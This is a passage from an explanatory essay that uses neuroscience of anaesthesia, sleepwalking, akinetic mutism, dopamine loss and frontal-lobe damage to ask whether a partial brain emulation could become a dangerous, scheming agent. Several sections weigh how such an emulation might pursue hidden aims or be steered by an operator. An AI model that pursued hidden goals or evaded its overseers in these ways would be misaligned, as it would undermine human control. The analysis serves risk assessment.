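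The effects of missing parts and faulty parts can also add up. Suppose a population of neurons starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 and a decision needs at least 5. Losing half the cells lowers the ratio to 5.7, which is still enough. Raising the noise in every cell by 40 per cent also lowers it to 5.7. Both together lower it to 4, and the decision becomes unreliable. Experiments that damage an otherwise perfect network therefore overestimate how much loss a partial emulation could tolerate, because its other errors would already have reduced its margin.

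Patients also have help that an emulation may lack. Their brains rewire for years, therapists train them, and families make allowances. An emulation with no plasticity would stay as it was at the start unless engineers improved it.

However, a project can choose which parts of the brain to copy most carefully, while nobody chooses where a stroke occurs. The brainstem, thalamus and other structures outside the cortex and cerebellum contain less than 1 per cent of the human brain's neurons, but they include many of the places where small lesions do the most harm. Simulating them would take almost no extra computing power, although their chemistry may be harder to measure than the wiring of the cortex. A team that left them out because it saw them as mere life support could end up with something like the isolated hemisphere, whereas giving them priority could allow it to leave out far more of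 the cortex and still have an agent.

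## What anaesthesia and partial waking show about coordination

A general anaesthetic changes only how the parts of a brain interact, whereas strokes, surgery and pruning all remove parts of a network. The patient's neurons, synapses and memories remain, and a few hours later the same person wakes up with the same plans. This makes anaesthesia the closest thing to an experiment on coordination alone. An emulation could have a similar coordination problem if it reproduced the cells and wiring well but got the chemistry or timing wrong.

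### How propofol disconnects the cortex

Propofol, a common general anaesthetic, acts mainly on GABA-A receptors, which carry most of the brain's fast inhibition. It makes each inhibitory signal stronger and longer. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, describes how this makes relay cells in the mouse thalamus add up their excitatory inputs less effectively and fire fewer spikes.

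Slow waves then appear across the cortex. Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021) recorded them in macaques in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, and found that neurons switched about once a second between active periods and periods of little or no firing. According to Kordas, responses to the outside world disappear soon after this rhythm begins in people with electrodes in the brain. Neighbouring neurons still influence one another within milliseconds, but only during the active periods.

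Slow waves make it hard for distant regions to work together. If each region were active 40 per cent of the time, and the regions' timings were unrelated, two given regions would be active together 16 per cent of the time, and three only 6 per cent. Recordings from people suggest that their slow waves are out of step from place to place, although those in macaques line up better. Even if the waves aligned perfectly, firing would still stop about once a second, so a region that stores an intention as continuous activity would have to recover it after every interruption.

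Propofol weakens the links among the frontal lobes, the parietal lobes and the thalamus, but the primary sensory areas may still respond to sights and sounds, as *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* (2026) reports. In one experiment in Kordas's review, coordination between brain areas failed before behaviour did. Two macaques had learned to keep a hand on a button until the end of each trial to earn a drink. As the propofol took effect, rhythms in an area for touch and an area for planning movement fell out of sync while the monkeys were still responding.

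Some of the disconnection happens inside single cells. The large output neurons of the cortex have a long branch that collects signals from other regions, while the main body of the cell receives more local input. When experimenters excited the far end of this branch, the cell fired strongly in awake mice but not under anaesthesia. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has no branches, so an emulation built from such neurons would lack this way of combining signals and would need a substitute.

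### Slower recovery from a disturbance

Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues (2024), in *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex*, measured how quickly cortical activity returns to normal after a disturbance. They used recordings from about 250 electrodes in four areas of cortex in two macaques, taken as the animals lost and regained consciousness. The monkeys heard half-second tones, sometimes followed half a second later by a puff of air. For every 15 seconds of recording, the researchers fitted a model that predicted the next millisecond of activity from the activity just before it. Each model also gave the speed at which different kinds of disturbance would die away.

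The slowest disturbances took nearly twice as long to fade under propofol. In awake animals, activity settled between the tone and the puff, but in unconscious animals it did not.

Eisen and colleagues call this destabilisation, although activity did return to normal instead of growing without limit. In the earlier error formula, this corresponds to λ moving closer to 1 without reaching it. Doubling the recovery time in the example where λ was 0.8 would raise λ to about 0.89 and the total error from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. An emulation with this fault would also often still be responding to one event when the next arrived.

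This effect seems odd for a drug that strengthens inhibition, but Eisen and colleagues also found that stronger inhibition made activity less stable in simulated networks with random connections. In Lab Manager, a trade magazine, Ila Fiete, one of the senior researchers, attributed this to inhibitory neurons also inhibiting one another. Huang and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their fly brain.

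By contrast, Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, used electrodes on the surface of the human brain and concluded that propofol makes activity more stable. *Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia* reports the same for monkeys under several drugs. Eisen and colleagues attribute these results to the method. The earlier kind of model predicted activity from only the latest moment, and when they tried it on their own recordings, it predicted worse than assuming that nothing would change. But *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* (2025), which uses mostly brain scans and covers five species from nematodes to humans, also finds that activity depends on its own past over a shorter time under anaesthesia, which is hard to reconcile with slower recovery.

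*Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* (Trafton, 2026) describes a newer study, from the same laboratories as Eisen's, that found slower recovery under two more drugs, ketamine and dexmedetomidine. This makes the finding more general but does not settle the argument over methods, because the researchers used the same method as Eisen's study. Both camps accept that an awake brain keeps its activity within a narrow range and that anaesthesia pushes it out of that range, but they disagree about the direction.

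### Measuring the response to a magnetic pulse

A test of coordination that doesn't depend on behaviour would help in assessing an emulation. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) developed one, the perturbational complexity index, for patients who cannot respond, and described it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*.

A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into one spot on the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record what happens over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this 150 times or more and average the results, which removes activity that the pulse did not cause. They then work out where in the cortex the signals came from and fill in a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if that place was responding at that moment and 0 otherwise.

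Finally, a program compresses the grid, much as a computer compresses a file. A thousand zeros in a row shrink to almost nothing, and so does any pattern that keeps repeating. A thousand coin tosses hardly shrink at all. The index is a ratio:

index = complexity of the recorded grid / complexity of a random grid with as many 1s

A high score therefore requires the pulse to affect many regions and those regions to respond in different ways.

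The table combines results from Casali and colleagues with the ketamine results from *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015).

| State | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost wholly paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Ketamine anaesthesia | 0.35–0.55 |
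| Minimally conscious after brain injury | 0.32–0.49 |
| Light propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep propofol anaesthesia | 0.13–0.30 |
| Deep sleep without rapid eye movements | 0.18–0.28 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |

A nearly silent emulation would score low because the pulse would die out close to where it started, leaving a grid of almost all zeros. If there were no response at all, nobody could calculate the index. A seizing emulation should also score low because all its regions would be doing the same thing, which compresses well. Casali and colleagues did not test people during seizures, so this prediction is based on how the index works. Anaesthetics produce milder versions of both failures. Sarasso and colleagues found that under propofol the response stayed near the stimulated spot. Under xenon, an anaesthetic gas, one large uniform wave spread over the cortex, much like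 the all-or-nothing waves in the rat circuit at high calcium. Both drugs gave low scores. An emulation full of random firing would also score low, because averaging removes anything that differs from one pulse to the next.

The test can be run on a simulated brain. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (2025) did so with 60 runs for each condition, and the simulated brain responded less when the modellers imitated anaesthetics or deep sleep. A project could screen an emulation this way before giving it a body, but an emulation that passed would not necessarily be an agent. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, the index identified 92 per cent of minimally conscious patients, but those capable of more complex behaviour did not score significantly higher than the others.

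### Ketamine and the active brain that does nothing

Ketamine acts mostly by blocking NMDA receptors, which respond to the excitatory transmitter glutamate, and does not strengthen inhibition as propofol does. Sarasso and colleagues gave it to six volunteers until they stopped responding. They scored an average of 0.44 on the index, compared with 0.48 when awake. The magnetic pulse set off a shifting pattern of activity across distant regions, much as it would in someone awake. Afterwards, all six described long, vivid dreams unrelated to the room they were in. Six volunteers given propofol and six given xenon remembered no experiences, except for one volunteer in the xenon group who had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking.

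So a brain can keep rich, varied activity while losing all contact with its surroundings. An emulation in this condition would show no behaviour, even though its neural activity would look fairly healthy.

Ketamine also makes it hard to rely on a single measure of coordination. It hardly lowers the complexity index, but in the newer study that Trafton describes, it slows recovery from disturbances, as propofol does. This may be because the index measures how varied a response is, while recovery time measures how long it lasts. Dose may matter too, since Kordas notes that brain activity becomes slower and less complex under deeper ketamine anaesthesia. MIT's *Different anesthetics, same result* (2025) also reports that under ketamine or dexmedetomidine, brain waves drift out of step within each hemisphere and into step between the two, whereas in an awake brain the hemispheres are usually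 not well aligned.

### Sedation and delirium

An emulation of moderate fidelity gets some things right by definition, so a partly awake brain is a better comparison for it than a deeply anaesthetised one.

Light sedation weakens coordination but does not destroy it. Casali and colleagues lightly sedated six volunteers with propofol. The volunteers responded only when someone prodded them or called their name loudly or repeatedly, and their scores fell between those of waking and unconscious people. Weak stimuli lose their effect first. Kordas reports that as the dose of propofol rises, people stop responding to clicks while they still respond to speech. Sedated people mainly do less, and nothing in these findings resembles a capable agent with strange aims.

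People coming round from an anaesthetic sometimes pass through a more disordered state called emergence delirium. Older patients who have it are usually confused and slow rather than combative. In *Emergence delirium is associated with increased postoperative delirium in elderly*, 37 per cent of 915 patients had it, most often ten minutes after they reached the recovery room, and 77 per cent of those cases were of this underactive kind.

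In the other form, patients may become violent, reopen wounds or pull out their own breathing tubes, according to *Prevalence of Emergence Delirium and Associated Factors among Older Patients*. Children with delirium typically thrash without apparent purpose and cry inconsolably. *Behavioral and Emotional Disorders in Children and Their Anesthetic Implications* gives an average duration of about 14 minutes and a maximum of about 45. The delirium nearly always ends without treatment.

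Pulling out a tube is perhaps the closest a delirious patient comes to pursuing a goal. The tube hurts, and removing it stops the pain. But the tube is within reach, pulling it out takes a few seconds, and the patient ignores what will happen next. An emulation in a comparable state could injure people or break things if it controlled a machine, but it would be bad at scheming.

### Organised behaviour in a brain that is half asleep

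Sleepwalking gives more support to the danger argument. It begins when a person wakes incompletely from deep sleep. *Shared local brain dynamics in pediatric and adult non-rapid eye movement parasomnias* (2026) reports that sleepwalking and related disorders affect up to 13 per cent of children and 2 per cent of adults. During an episode, people sit up, walk about or speak, with little awareness of their surroundings.

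A few recordings suggest why. *Adult NREM Parasomnias* describes a patient who had an episode while electrodes were implanted deep in the brain. Areas for movement, and the cingulate cortex on the brain's inner surface, showed the fast rhythms of waking. Areas of the frontal and parietal lobes that combine information from many sources showed the slow waves of deep sleep, even stronger than before the episode. In a handful of similar cases reviewed in *Violent and Complex Behaviors and Non-Restorative Sleep Are the Main Features*, regions involved in emotion were also awake, while the hippocampus was asleep. This would fit how sleepwalkers behave. They move about, sometimes with strong emotion, but they are confused, don't feel pain and often remember nothing.

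The evidence for this picture comes from very few people, nearly all with epilepsy severe enough to need electrodes. The picture is also simpler than the recordings, in which fast and slow rhythms sometimes appeared in the same region at once. A 2025 review, *Brain localization and morphological changes in NREM parasomnias*, calls the findings across the field highly inconsistent, partly because researchers recorded at different times and mixed different disorders together. Other evidence supports the general idea that parts of a cortex can be in different states. *Global and Regional Vigilance* (2026) describes sleep-like activity in the visual cortex of sleep-deprived monkeys that were awake and doing a visual task.

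Most sleepwalking episodes last no more than a few minutes, though some go on for half an hour or longer. Sleepwalkers open doors and avoid furniture, but they may also urinate in a wardrobe or walk out of an upstairs window. In the most famous case, in 1987, a Canadian named Kenneth Parks drove some 20 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house at night, attacked them both and killed his mother-in-law. A jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him. If the jury was right, a half-sleeping brain can drive a car through a city. But Parks knew the route, and nobody recorded his brain activity on the way, so the case is only weak evidence that such a brain can sustain flexible action beyond skilled habit.

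Nobody seems to have given sleepwalkers anything like a devaluation test, which would be very hard to arrange. People who eat in their sleep offer a hint of how it might turn out. They go to the kitchen, find food and sometimes cook, which looks goal-directed. Yet some eat raw meat, still-frozen food or things that aren't food. They seem to seek food without much regard for whether it is worth eating, as a reflexive system would. This evidence is weak, though, because they may not be able to tell what they are eating.

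A partial emulation might well end up like a sleepwalker, with good motor and emotional circuits and poor frontal ones. Sleepwalking is probably the best natural example of competent action without judgement. Sleepwalkers are also usually forgetful and easily steered back to bed. A sleepwalking emulation would need to remember a plan to follow it over days, but the hippocampus and frontal lobes, which would hold the plan, seem to be asleep in sleepwalkers.

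### What comes back first after deep anaesthesia

People regain their faculties one by one as they wake from anaesthesia, and the order might show which faculties need the most coordination. In *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021) anaesthetised 30 healthy volunteers with the gas isoflurane for three hours. Once the gas was off, a recording told the volunteers every 30 seconds to squeeze their left or right hand. As soon as a volunteer obeyed two sets of commands in a row, the researchers began six computer tests, which they repeated every half hour for three hours. Another 30 volunteers stayed awake and took the same tests, because people improve at such tests with practice, which could have hidden lasting harm.

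Abstract reasoning was among the first abilities to return, although the researchers had expected it to be the last. To test it, they had volunteers decide which of two pairs of objects a new object belonged with, without telling them the rule. The volunteers did comparatively well even in the first round and soon approached their normal level. Processing speed, attention and reaction time took longer to recover. After three hours the volunteers were about as accurate as those who had stayed awake, but still a little slower on several tests.

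An emulation with slightly poor coordination could show the same unevenness, solving a short puzzle well but failing to stay alert for an hour. Anyone who tested only the puzzle would overrate the emulation. Recordings of its brain activity could also make it seem more capable than it is. Mashour and colleagues found that the complexity of the volunteers' spontaneous brain waves had returned to normal just before they obeyed the first commands, yet they then did badly on all six tests.

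Simple behaviour can lead to the reverse mistake. Researchers often judge that a rat is awake again when it rolls over onto its feet. In *Return of the Righting Reflex Does Not Portend Recovery of Cognitive Function*, Vincent, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained rats to watch five windows on a touchscreen and choose the correct one for food. They concluded that a rat that can right itself has not necessarily recovered its ability to do this task. An emulated animal that stands up and walks could likewise be far from having a working mind.

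### Fading out or switching off

If agency faded gradually as coordination got worse, partial emulations would range widely in competence, with many in the middle. If agency was lost abruptly once coordination fell below some level, few would be in the middle, roughly as the LessWrong commenter predicted.

The evidence is mixed on whether coordination changes gradually or abruptly. Scores on the complexity index take intermediate values under light sedation, recovery from disturbances slows steadily as the dose rises, and abilities return over hours. But in *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition*, Pullon, Warnaby and Sleigh (2022) slowly raised the level of propofol in 16 volunteers and linked the loss of responses to an abrupt change in how their brain regions were connected.

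These findings need not conflict, because a gradual cause can have a steep effect. If responding to a command takes five regions in a row, and each passes the signal on correctly 90 per cent of the time, the chain works 59 per cent of the time. If each region's reliability drops to 70 per cent, the chain works 17 per cent of the time, and at 50 per cent it works only 3 per cent of the time. Abilities that depend on short chains would therefore last much longer than those that depend on long ones, so an emulation losing coordination would still pull its hand away from a flame well after it could no longer plan a meal.

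The point of failure also depends on the brain's starting state. Animals from insects to mammals lose consciousness and wake up at different concentrations of the same drug, which Kordas describes as hysteresis. Both states can sustain themselves for a while, so at some doses an awake animal stays awake and an unconscious one stays unconscious. An emulation could have the same property. If engineers switched one on from rest and saw nothing useful, they might conclude that its settings were wrong, even though the same settings would have kept it running from an active state. Testing from several starting states would guard against this mistake.

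### Where the comparison stops

An anaesthetic reaches the whole brain at once, and that brain is otherwise correct. It causes the same few molecular changes everywhere, and they wear off, though their effects are not perfectly even. In mice given isoflurane, for instance, one kind of inhibitory neuron changes its activity earlier than another. The errors in an emulation would differ from region to region and cell to cell, and would stay until someone fixed them. A sleepwalker's frontal lobes still have everything they need to stop the sleepwalker at the window once they wake up, whereas an emulation's frontal lobes might lack that judgement entirely.

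This matters most for repairing an emulation. Bastos and colleagues roused macaques by electrically stimulating the thalamus while still giving them propofol. One intervention was enough because a single drug had caused the whole disturbance. An emulation whose only serious fault was one wrong brain-wide setting, such as the level of a neuromodulator, might become coherent just as suddenly when someone corrected it. If thousands of unrelated errors had disrupted its coordination, the same correction would probably leave it disordered in a different way.

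## Starting to act and holding on to a goal

A brain can be awake and capable of coordinated movement yet do nothing, or be busy all day and finish nothing it starts. Intelligence tests tend to miss both problems because the examiner chooses each task, says when to begin and keeps the person working until the end. Engineers would give an emulation the same help if they judged it by how well it answered their questions.

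### People who can act but don't

In akinetic mutism, a rare result of brain damage, a person is awake and watches what happens nearby but hardly moves or speaks. Arnts, van Erp and colleagues, in *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism*, describe patients who seem indifferent to pain, hunger and thirst, and who don't start eating or drinking on their own. Yet they can still move and talk. In some, a ringing telephone immediately brings back speech and movement, but both disappear again when the ringing stops. One woman, asked why she had not talked during her illness, answered that "nothing ever came to mind". Neurologists call the milder form abulia.

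An emulation in this state would act only in response to a strong enough prompt. It might still be useful, since an operator could supply the prompts. But a scheming agent has to start things that nobody asked for, which this emulation would not do.

In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, Darby, Joutsa and colleagues collected 28 cases in which damage to one part of the brain had caused akinetic mutism or abulia. Across the cases, the damage was in five different places. For four of the five, Arnts and colleagues also cite patients who had damage there without developing akinetic mutism.

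| Site | Share of the 28 cases | Damage there without akinetic mutism |
|---|---|---|
| Globus pallidus | 29% | Surgery on both sides for movement disorders |
| Thalamus | 25% | Surgery on both sides for psychiatric disorders |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 21% | Surgical cuts on both sides |
| Caudate nucleus | 18% | Extensive damage on both sides in some patients |
| Brainstem | 11% | None cited |

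(The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because one lesion can cover two sites.)

The sites belong to a loop. The frontal lobes, including the anterior cingulate cortex on their inner surface, send signals to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that includes the caudate. The striatum acts on the globus pallidus, which acts on the thalamus, which sends signals back to the frontal lobes. Neurons in the midbrain, the top of the brainstem, supply the loop with dopamine. Damage anywhere in the loop can stop a person from starting to act, which explains why such different injuries have similar effects.

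It is harder to explain why so many patients with similar damage do not develop akinetic mutism. Darby and colleagues suggest that in psychiatric patients the cingulate cortex was already working abnormally, so cutting it had less effect. They also laid all 28 lesions over a map of connections in a thousand healthy people and found that every lesion was in a place connected to one network around the anterior cingulate. This method is now in dispute. VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026) reports a reanalysis in which the method linked all kinds of brain changes, even randomly generated ones, to much the same networks. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (2026) reports that the method's proponents say comparing one condition with another deals with the problem. Darby and colleagues did compare their lesions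 with 25 that had paralysed one side of the body, and the cingulate connection was stronger for akinetic mutism. Martijn van den Heuvel, who led the reanalysis, does not accept that such comparisons are enough.

Whichever side is right, an emulation would probably have faults at every stage of the loop, whereas most of these patients had only one. Arnts and colleagues cite a series of 64 caudate lesions, of which 18 (28 per cent) caused abulia. If a fault at each of the five sites carried the same risk, independently of the others, an emulation with all five faults would have a 19 per cent chance of avoiding abulia (0.72^5). The independence is a guess, and a modest error is not the same as a lesion, but on this estimate failing to start could be common among partial emulations.

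### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Mice can come close to having a perfectly wired brain that lacks only one neuromodulator, a condition found in no human patient. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, disabled a gene that neurons need to make dopamine, then restored it in the cells that make a related chemical, noradrenaline, so that only dopamine was missing. The neurons that usually release dopamine looked normal, as did their connections and most features of the cells they connect to. A few weeks after birth, the mice became inactive and stopped feeding.

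Zhou and Palmiter then injected the mice with levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Within minutes the mice moved and ate more than ordinary mice, and with continued injections they grew almost normally. Evidently they had already been able to walk and eat before the injections. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, restoring dopamine in the striatum to only 10 per cent of its normal level is enough for normal feeding and survival.

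Dopamine does more than make an animal energetic. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave mice two levers, one of which delivered food. Dopamine-deficient mice given levodopa learned as well as normal mice to prefer the food lever. Those given caffeine, which makes them move about and feed, showed no preference. The steady current that cortex modellers use in place of neuromodulators may act more like caffeine than levodopa, so an emulation that ran on it could be active without pursuing a goal.

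A later study had more mixed results. Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, kept dopamine-deficient mice alive to adulthood on levodopa and then withheld it. A day after the last dose, dopamine in the striatum was below 2 per cent of normal. When the lights went out, which is when mice are usually active, these mice moved roughly as much as normal ones. They started eating about as often and spent about as much time eating, but ate much less. After three days without levodopa they were less active in their cages but still went to the food, and in unfamiliar surroundings they became hyperactive.

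So the mice did not lose all drive. Fujita and colleagues think that mechanisms independent of dopamine may compensate, though each group had only six mice and all had grown up with regular levodopa. Some of the trouble may also be mechanical, since these mice struggle with hard pellets and the researchers fed them gel. A mouse that keeps going to its food and still loses weight has some initiative, but not enough to survive. An emulation without dopamine might likewise start many things and get little out of any of them.

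### How cheap the repair might be

An emulation without neuromodulators would therefore probably do very little unless prompted. Someone who believes the danger argument can reply that this is a poor safeguard, because one missing signal may be easy to restore. For example, Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and levodopa pills help patients move even though the drug isn't delivered to the right synapses at the right moments.

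The same has worked for some people with akinetic mutism. In 1981 Elliott Ross and Malcolm Stewart treated a patient whose tumour had cut the fibres that carry dopamine forward from the midbrain. They gave increasing doses of bromocriptine, a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly, and the patient's movement and behaviour improved greatly. The equivalent in a simulation would be to raise one number for every cell that has the receptors, if the project knew which cells those were.

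A toy rule shows why the improvement can be so sudden. Suppose that an action begins when

dopamine level × value of the outcome > effort

With a dopamine level of 1, an outcome worth 10 and an effort of 4, the person acts because dopamine times outcome is 10, which exceeds the effort. If dopamine falls to 0.3, the product is only 3 and the person does nothing. If a ringing telephone briefly raises the outcome's worth to 15, the product rises to 4.5 and the person answers. Raising dopamine to 0.5 restores the original action, although half the dopamine is still missing. In line with this, Arnts and colleagues report that bromocriptine seems to work only above some threshold dose.

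The repair is less dependable than the best cases suggest. Levodopa needs surviving neurons to convert it to dopamine and release it, while an agonist needs only the receptors. In line with this, *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* reports that agonists seem to help with akinetic mutism but levodopa does not, and that even agonists may fail when the injury has destroyed receptors in the cingulate cortex. However, *Levodopa-responsive parkinsonism with akinetic mutism after ventriculo-peritoneal shunt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a 19-year-old man who developed akinetic mutism after surgeons fitted a tube to drain fluid from his brain, and who improved dramatically on levodopa. Most of this evidence comes from reports of single patients, and doctors are more likely to publish successes than failures. Arnts and colleagues warn that most of the studies lacked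 blinding and formal tests of behaviour.

The right drug may not act on dopamine. Zolpidem is a sleeping pill that strengthens inhibition, yet a single dose sometimes briefly rouses people with akinetic mutism. One theory is that their globus pallidus is overactive and suppresses the thalamus, and that zolpidem quiets the globus pallidus. But other patients have the condition because their globus pallidus is damaged, which the theory cannot easily explain. Doctors have to find the right drug by trial and error on a patient, but engineers could run such trials on saved copies of an emulation.

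### Animals without a cortex

Experiments on rats suggest that a project could get drive right before it gets the cortex right. According to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, rats with almost no neocortex (the layered sheet that makes up most of a mammal's cortex) still feed, groom, swim, find their way about and fight. They also mate with more than 95 per cent of it gone. But they often do these things at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

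They can also learn. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by David Oakley, who trained rats to run through an apparatus for food. Rats that had lost 98.8 per cent of their neocortex completed the preliminary training in as many trials as intact rats. *Space and Memory (Far) Beyond the Hippocampus* reviews older work on rats that had lost both the cortex and the hippocampus. These rats could build nests, forage and return to where they had started, and could even learn complex spatial tasks if the experimenters prevented them from making mistakes.

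A rat that can learn a route only when it can't make a wrong turn may be acquiring a chain of movements, which is closer to a habit than a plan. These animals have drive and can find and use what they need, but there is little evidence that they would pass a devaluation test. In many of the experiments, surgeons had also removed the cortex soon after birth, when the rest of the brain could still adapt.

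People need the cortex more than rats do. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites observations of children born without a cerebral cortex, who smile and laugh with pleasure, and arch their backs and cry when they dislike something. These children clearly have likes and dislikes, but they depend on other people for nearly everything.

These findings help show which partial emulations would be dangerous. The largest detailed simulations are of cortex, but drive depends on deeper structures. An accurate emulation of cortex alone might solve the problems it was given without ever wanting anything. If an emulation instead had a crude cortex and accurate deeper structures, it would be less clever but more likely to pursue things on its own.

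### High scores and a disordered life

Once an agent has started acting, it has to keep working toward the same goal. Damage to the frontal lobes can impair this ability without affecting intelligence. In *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, Loring and Meador (2006) recount the case of E.V.R., whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio first described in 1985. He was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. After surgeons removed it, he had damage to the underside and lower inner surface of the lobes.

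Two years later his verbal IQ was 120 and his memory score 140, where the average is 100. He did well on a card-sorting test that psychologists use to detect frontal damage. Meanwhile he had put all his savings into a building partnership with a man his employer had fired, and lost them. Several employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation, and two marriages ended. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. Before a small purchase he compared brands, prices and methods of buying at length. Yet when an examiner described a social or moral problem, he gave a sensible answer.

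E.V.R. still had goals of his own. He tried to persuade a woman he hoped to marry to back a business that would take wealthy people on holiday in a motor home. He showed more initiative than anyone with akinetic mutism does, and he was clearly an agent, though not a very effective one. An emulation like him would pass almost any written exam, including one on ethics, but would badly mismanage whatever it was put in charge of.

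Observers can miss this for a long time. The railway foreman Phineas Gage survived an iron rod through his frontal lobes in 1848. His doctor reported that Gage devised many plans and abandoned each as soon as he had arranged it, but this report didn't appear until 1868. Until then, most American medical journals that mentioned Gage followed Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon who had examined him and thought him quite recovered in body and mind.

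Loring and Meador describe another patient, K.M., whose case is relevant to deciding what to do with a badly copied region. A head injury at 16 had damaged both his frontal lobes and left him with epilepsy. He forgot errands halfway through, and he became violent and destructive. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes. K.M. became pleasant and considerate, served in the army until a seizure forced him to leave, and had no trouble finding work. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, though practice and a different version of the test may account for some of the gain.

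K.M.'s doctors concluded that abnormal tissue can do more harm than having no tissue there at all. If that holds for emulations, a team could sometimes improve one by deleting a region it had copied badly. Studies of clean surgical removal would also underestimate the damage from a region that is present but sends the wrong signals.

### Losing the thread

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, designed tests that come closer to ordinary life. They studied three people with head injuries that involved the front of the frontal lobes. In one test, the patients ran errands in a shopping street near a London hospital. They had to buy items such as a brown loaf and gather the information needed to send a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. In another test, they had six simple tasks and had to decide how to divide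 their time among them.

Each test lasted between 15 and 30 minutes, and all three patients had severe difficulty. They typically spent too long on one task and neglected the others. All had scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two had done well on other tests of the frontal lobes. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. They argue that the patients formed intentions but could not later recall them without a reminder in front of them.

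Short tests can miss an agent's tendency to lose its goal. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of losing its goal in any minute and never recovers it. It has an 86 per cent chance of still having the goal after a 15-minute test, but less than a 1 per cent chance after an eight-hour day. If it instead has a 10 per cent chance of remembering the goal in each minute after losing it, it will have the goal in mind about 91 per cent of the time in the long run. Over a long day, being able to return to a goal therefore matters more than never losing it.

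This also suggests a simple repair. In 2002 Tom Manly and colleagues gave ten people with brain injuries a set of jobs modelled on running a hotel, with too little time to finish any of them properly. In one condition, the patients heard an occasional tone, which they knew was a cue to think about what they were doing. The tone contained no information about the jobs, but with it they did about as well as healthy people. A program that interrupts an emulation every few minutes to restate its goal would be very easy to write, so disorganisation of this sort would do little to stop a team that wants the emulation to work. If the emulation had no goal of its own, the reminder would only supply the goal that the team put in it.

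Reminders would not prevent every kind of lapse. *Binet's Error* describes a test that the psychologist John Duncan devised. Letters and digits flash past in pairs, and participants have to read out only the letters on one side, switching sides when they see a certain cue. Many people with frontal damage fail to follow some of these rules even though they understand and remember them. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* summarises the standard account of this "goal neglect", in which participants can state the rules both before and after breaking them. Asking an emulation to repeat its instructions would therefore not reveal whether it would follow them.

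Goal neglect also occurs in healthy older people with low fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Duncan attributes this to complicated instructions overloading a limited capacity to keep every part of a task active. Goal neglect would then be a matter of degree, so an emulation with slightly reduced capacity might follow three rules but drop the fourth. Failure on errands seems to have a separate cause. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reviews studies in which lower fluid intelligence fully explained patients' poor scores on card sorting and some other standard tests, but not their trouble managing several tasks. Engineers who improved an emulation's ability to solve puzzles should therefore not expect it to get better at managing its daily activities.

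### Borrowed goals

Some patients with frontal lobe damage seem to take their goals from their surroundings. The French neurologist François Lhermitte called this utilisation behaviour, in which a patient sees an object and uses it without instruction or evident need. Loring and Meador describe two of his patients, an engineer and a woman who had done domestic work, both of whom had had tumours removed from the left frontal lobe. Lhermitte took them to a room with a buffet and about twenty people. The engineer helped himself to food, while the woman unstacked chairs, arranged the glasses and offered to serve. When Lhermitte quietly said "museum" in an apartment, the engineer began to study the paintings on the walls.

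Both behaviours were complex. They fitted the setting and drew on the patient's past, and someone watching for a minute would have thought the patient had a purpose. The patients also believed that they had acted of their own accord. But the purpose lasted only as long as the setting. Anyone who controlled what an emulation like this saw could easily steer it, and its own account of why it acted would be unreliable. A bad operator could use it to do harm, but it would be poorly suited to pursuing a hidden aim of its own across changing circumstances.

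The same patient can have trouble both starting actions and organising them. In *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues describe a woman with massive damage to both frontal lobes after a viral brain infection. She alternated between impulsiveness and apathy, and the only things she started on her own were eating and playing games, which she had a heightened urge to do. An emulation with a badly copied frontal lobe could similarly have a couple of strong wants but be unable to organise a life around them.

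### Drugs that redirect pursuit

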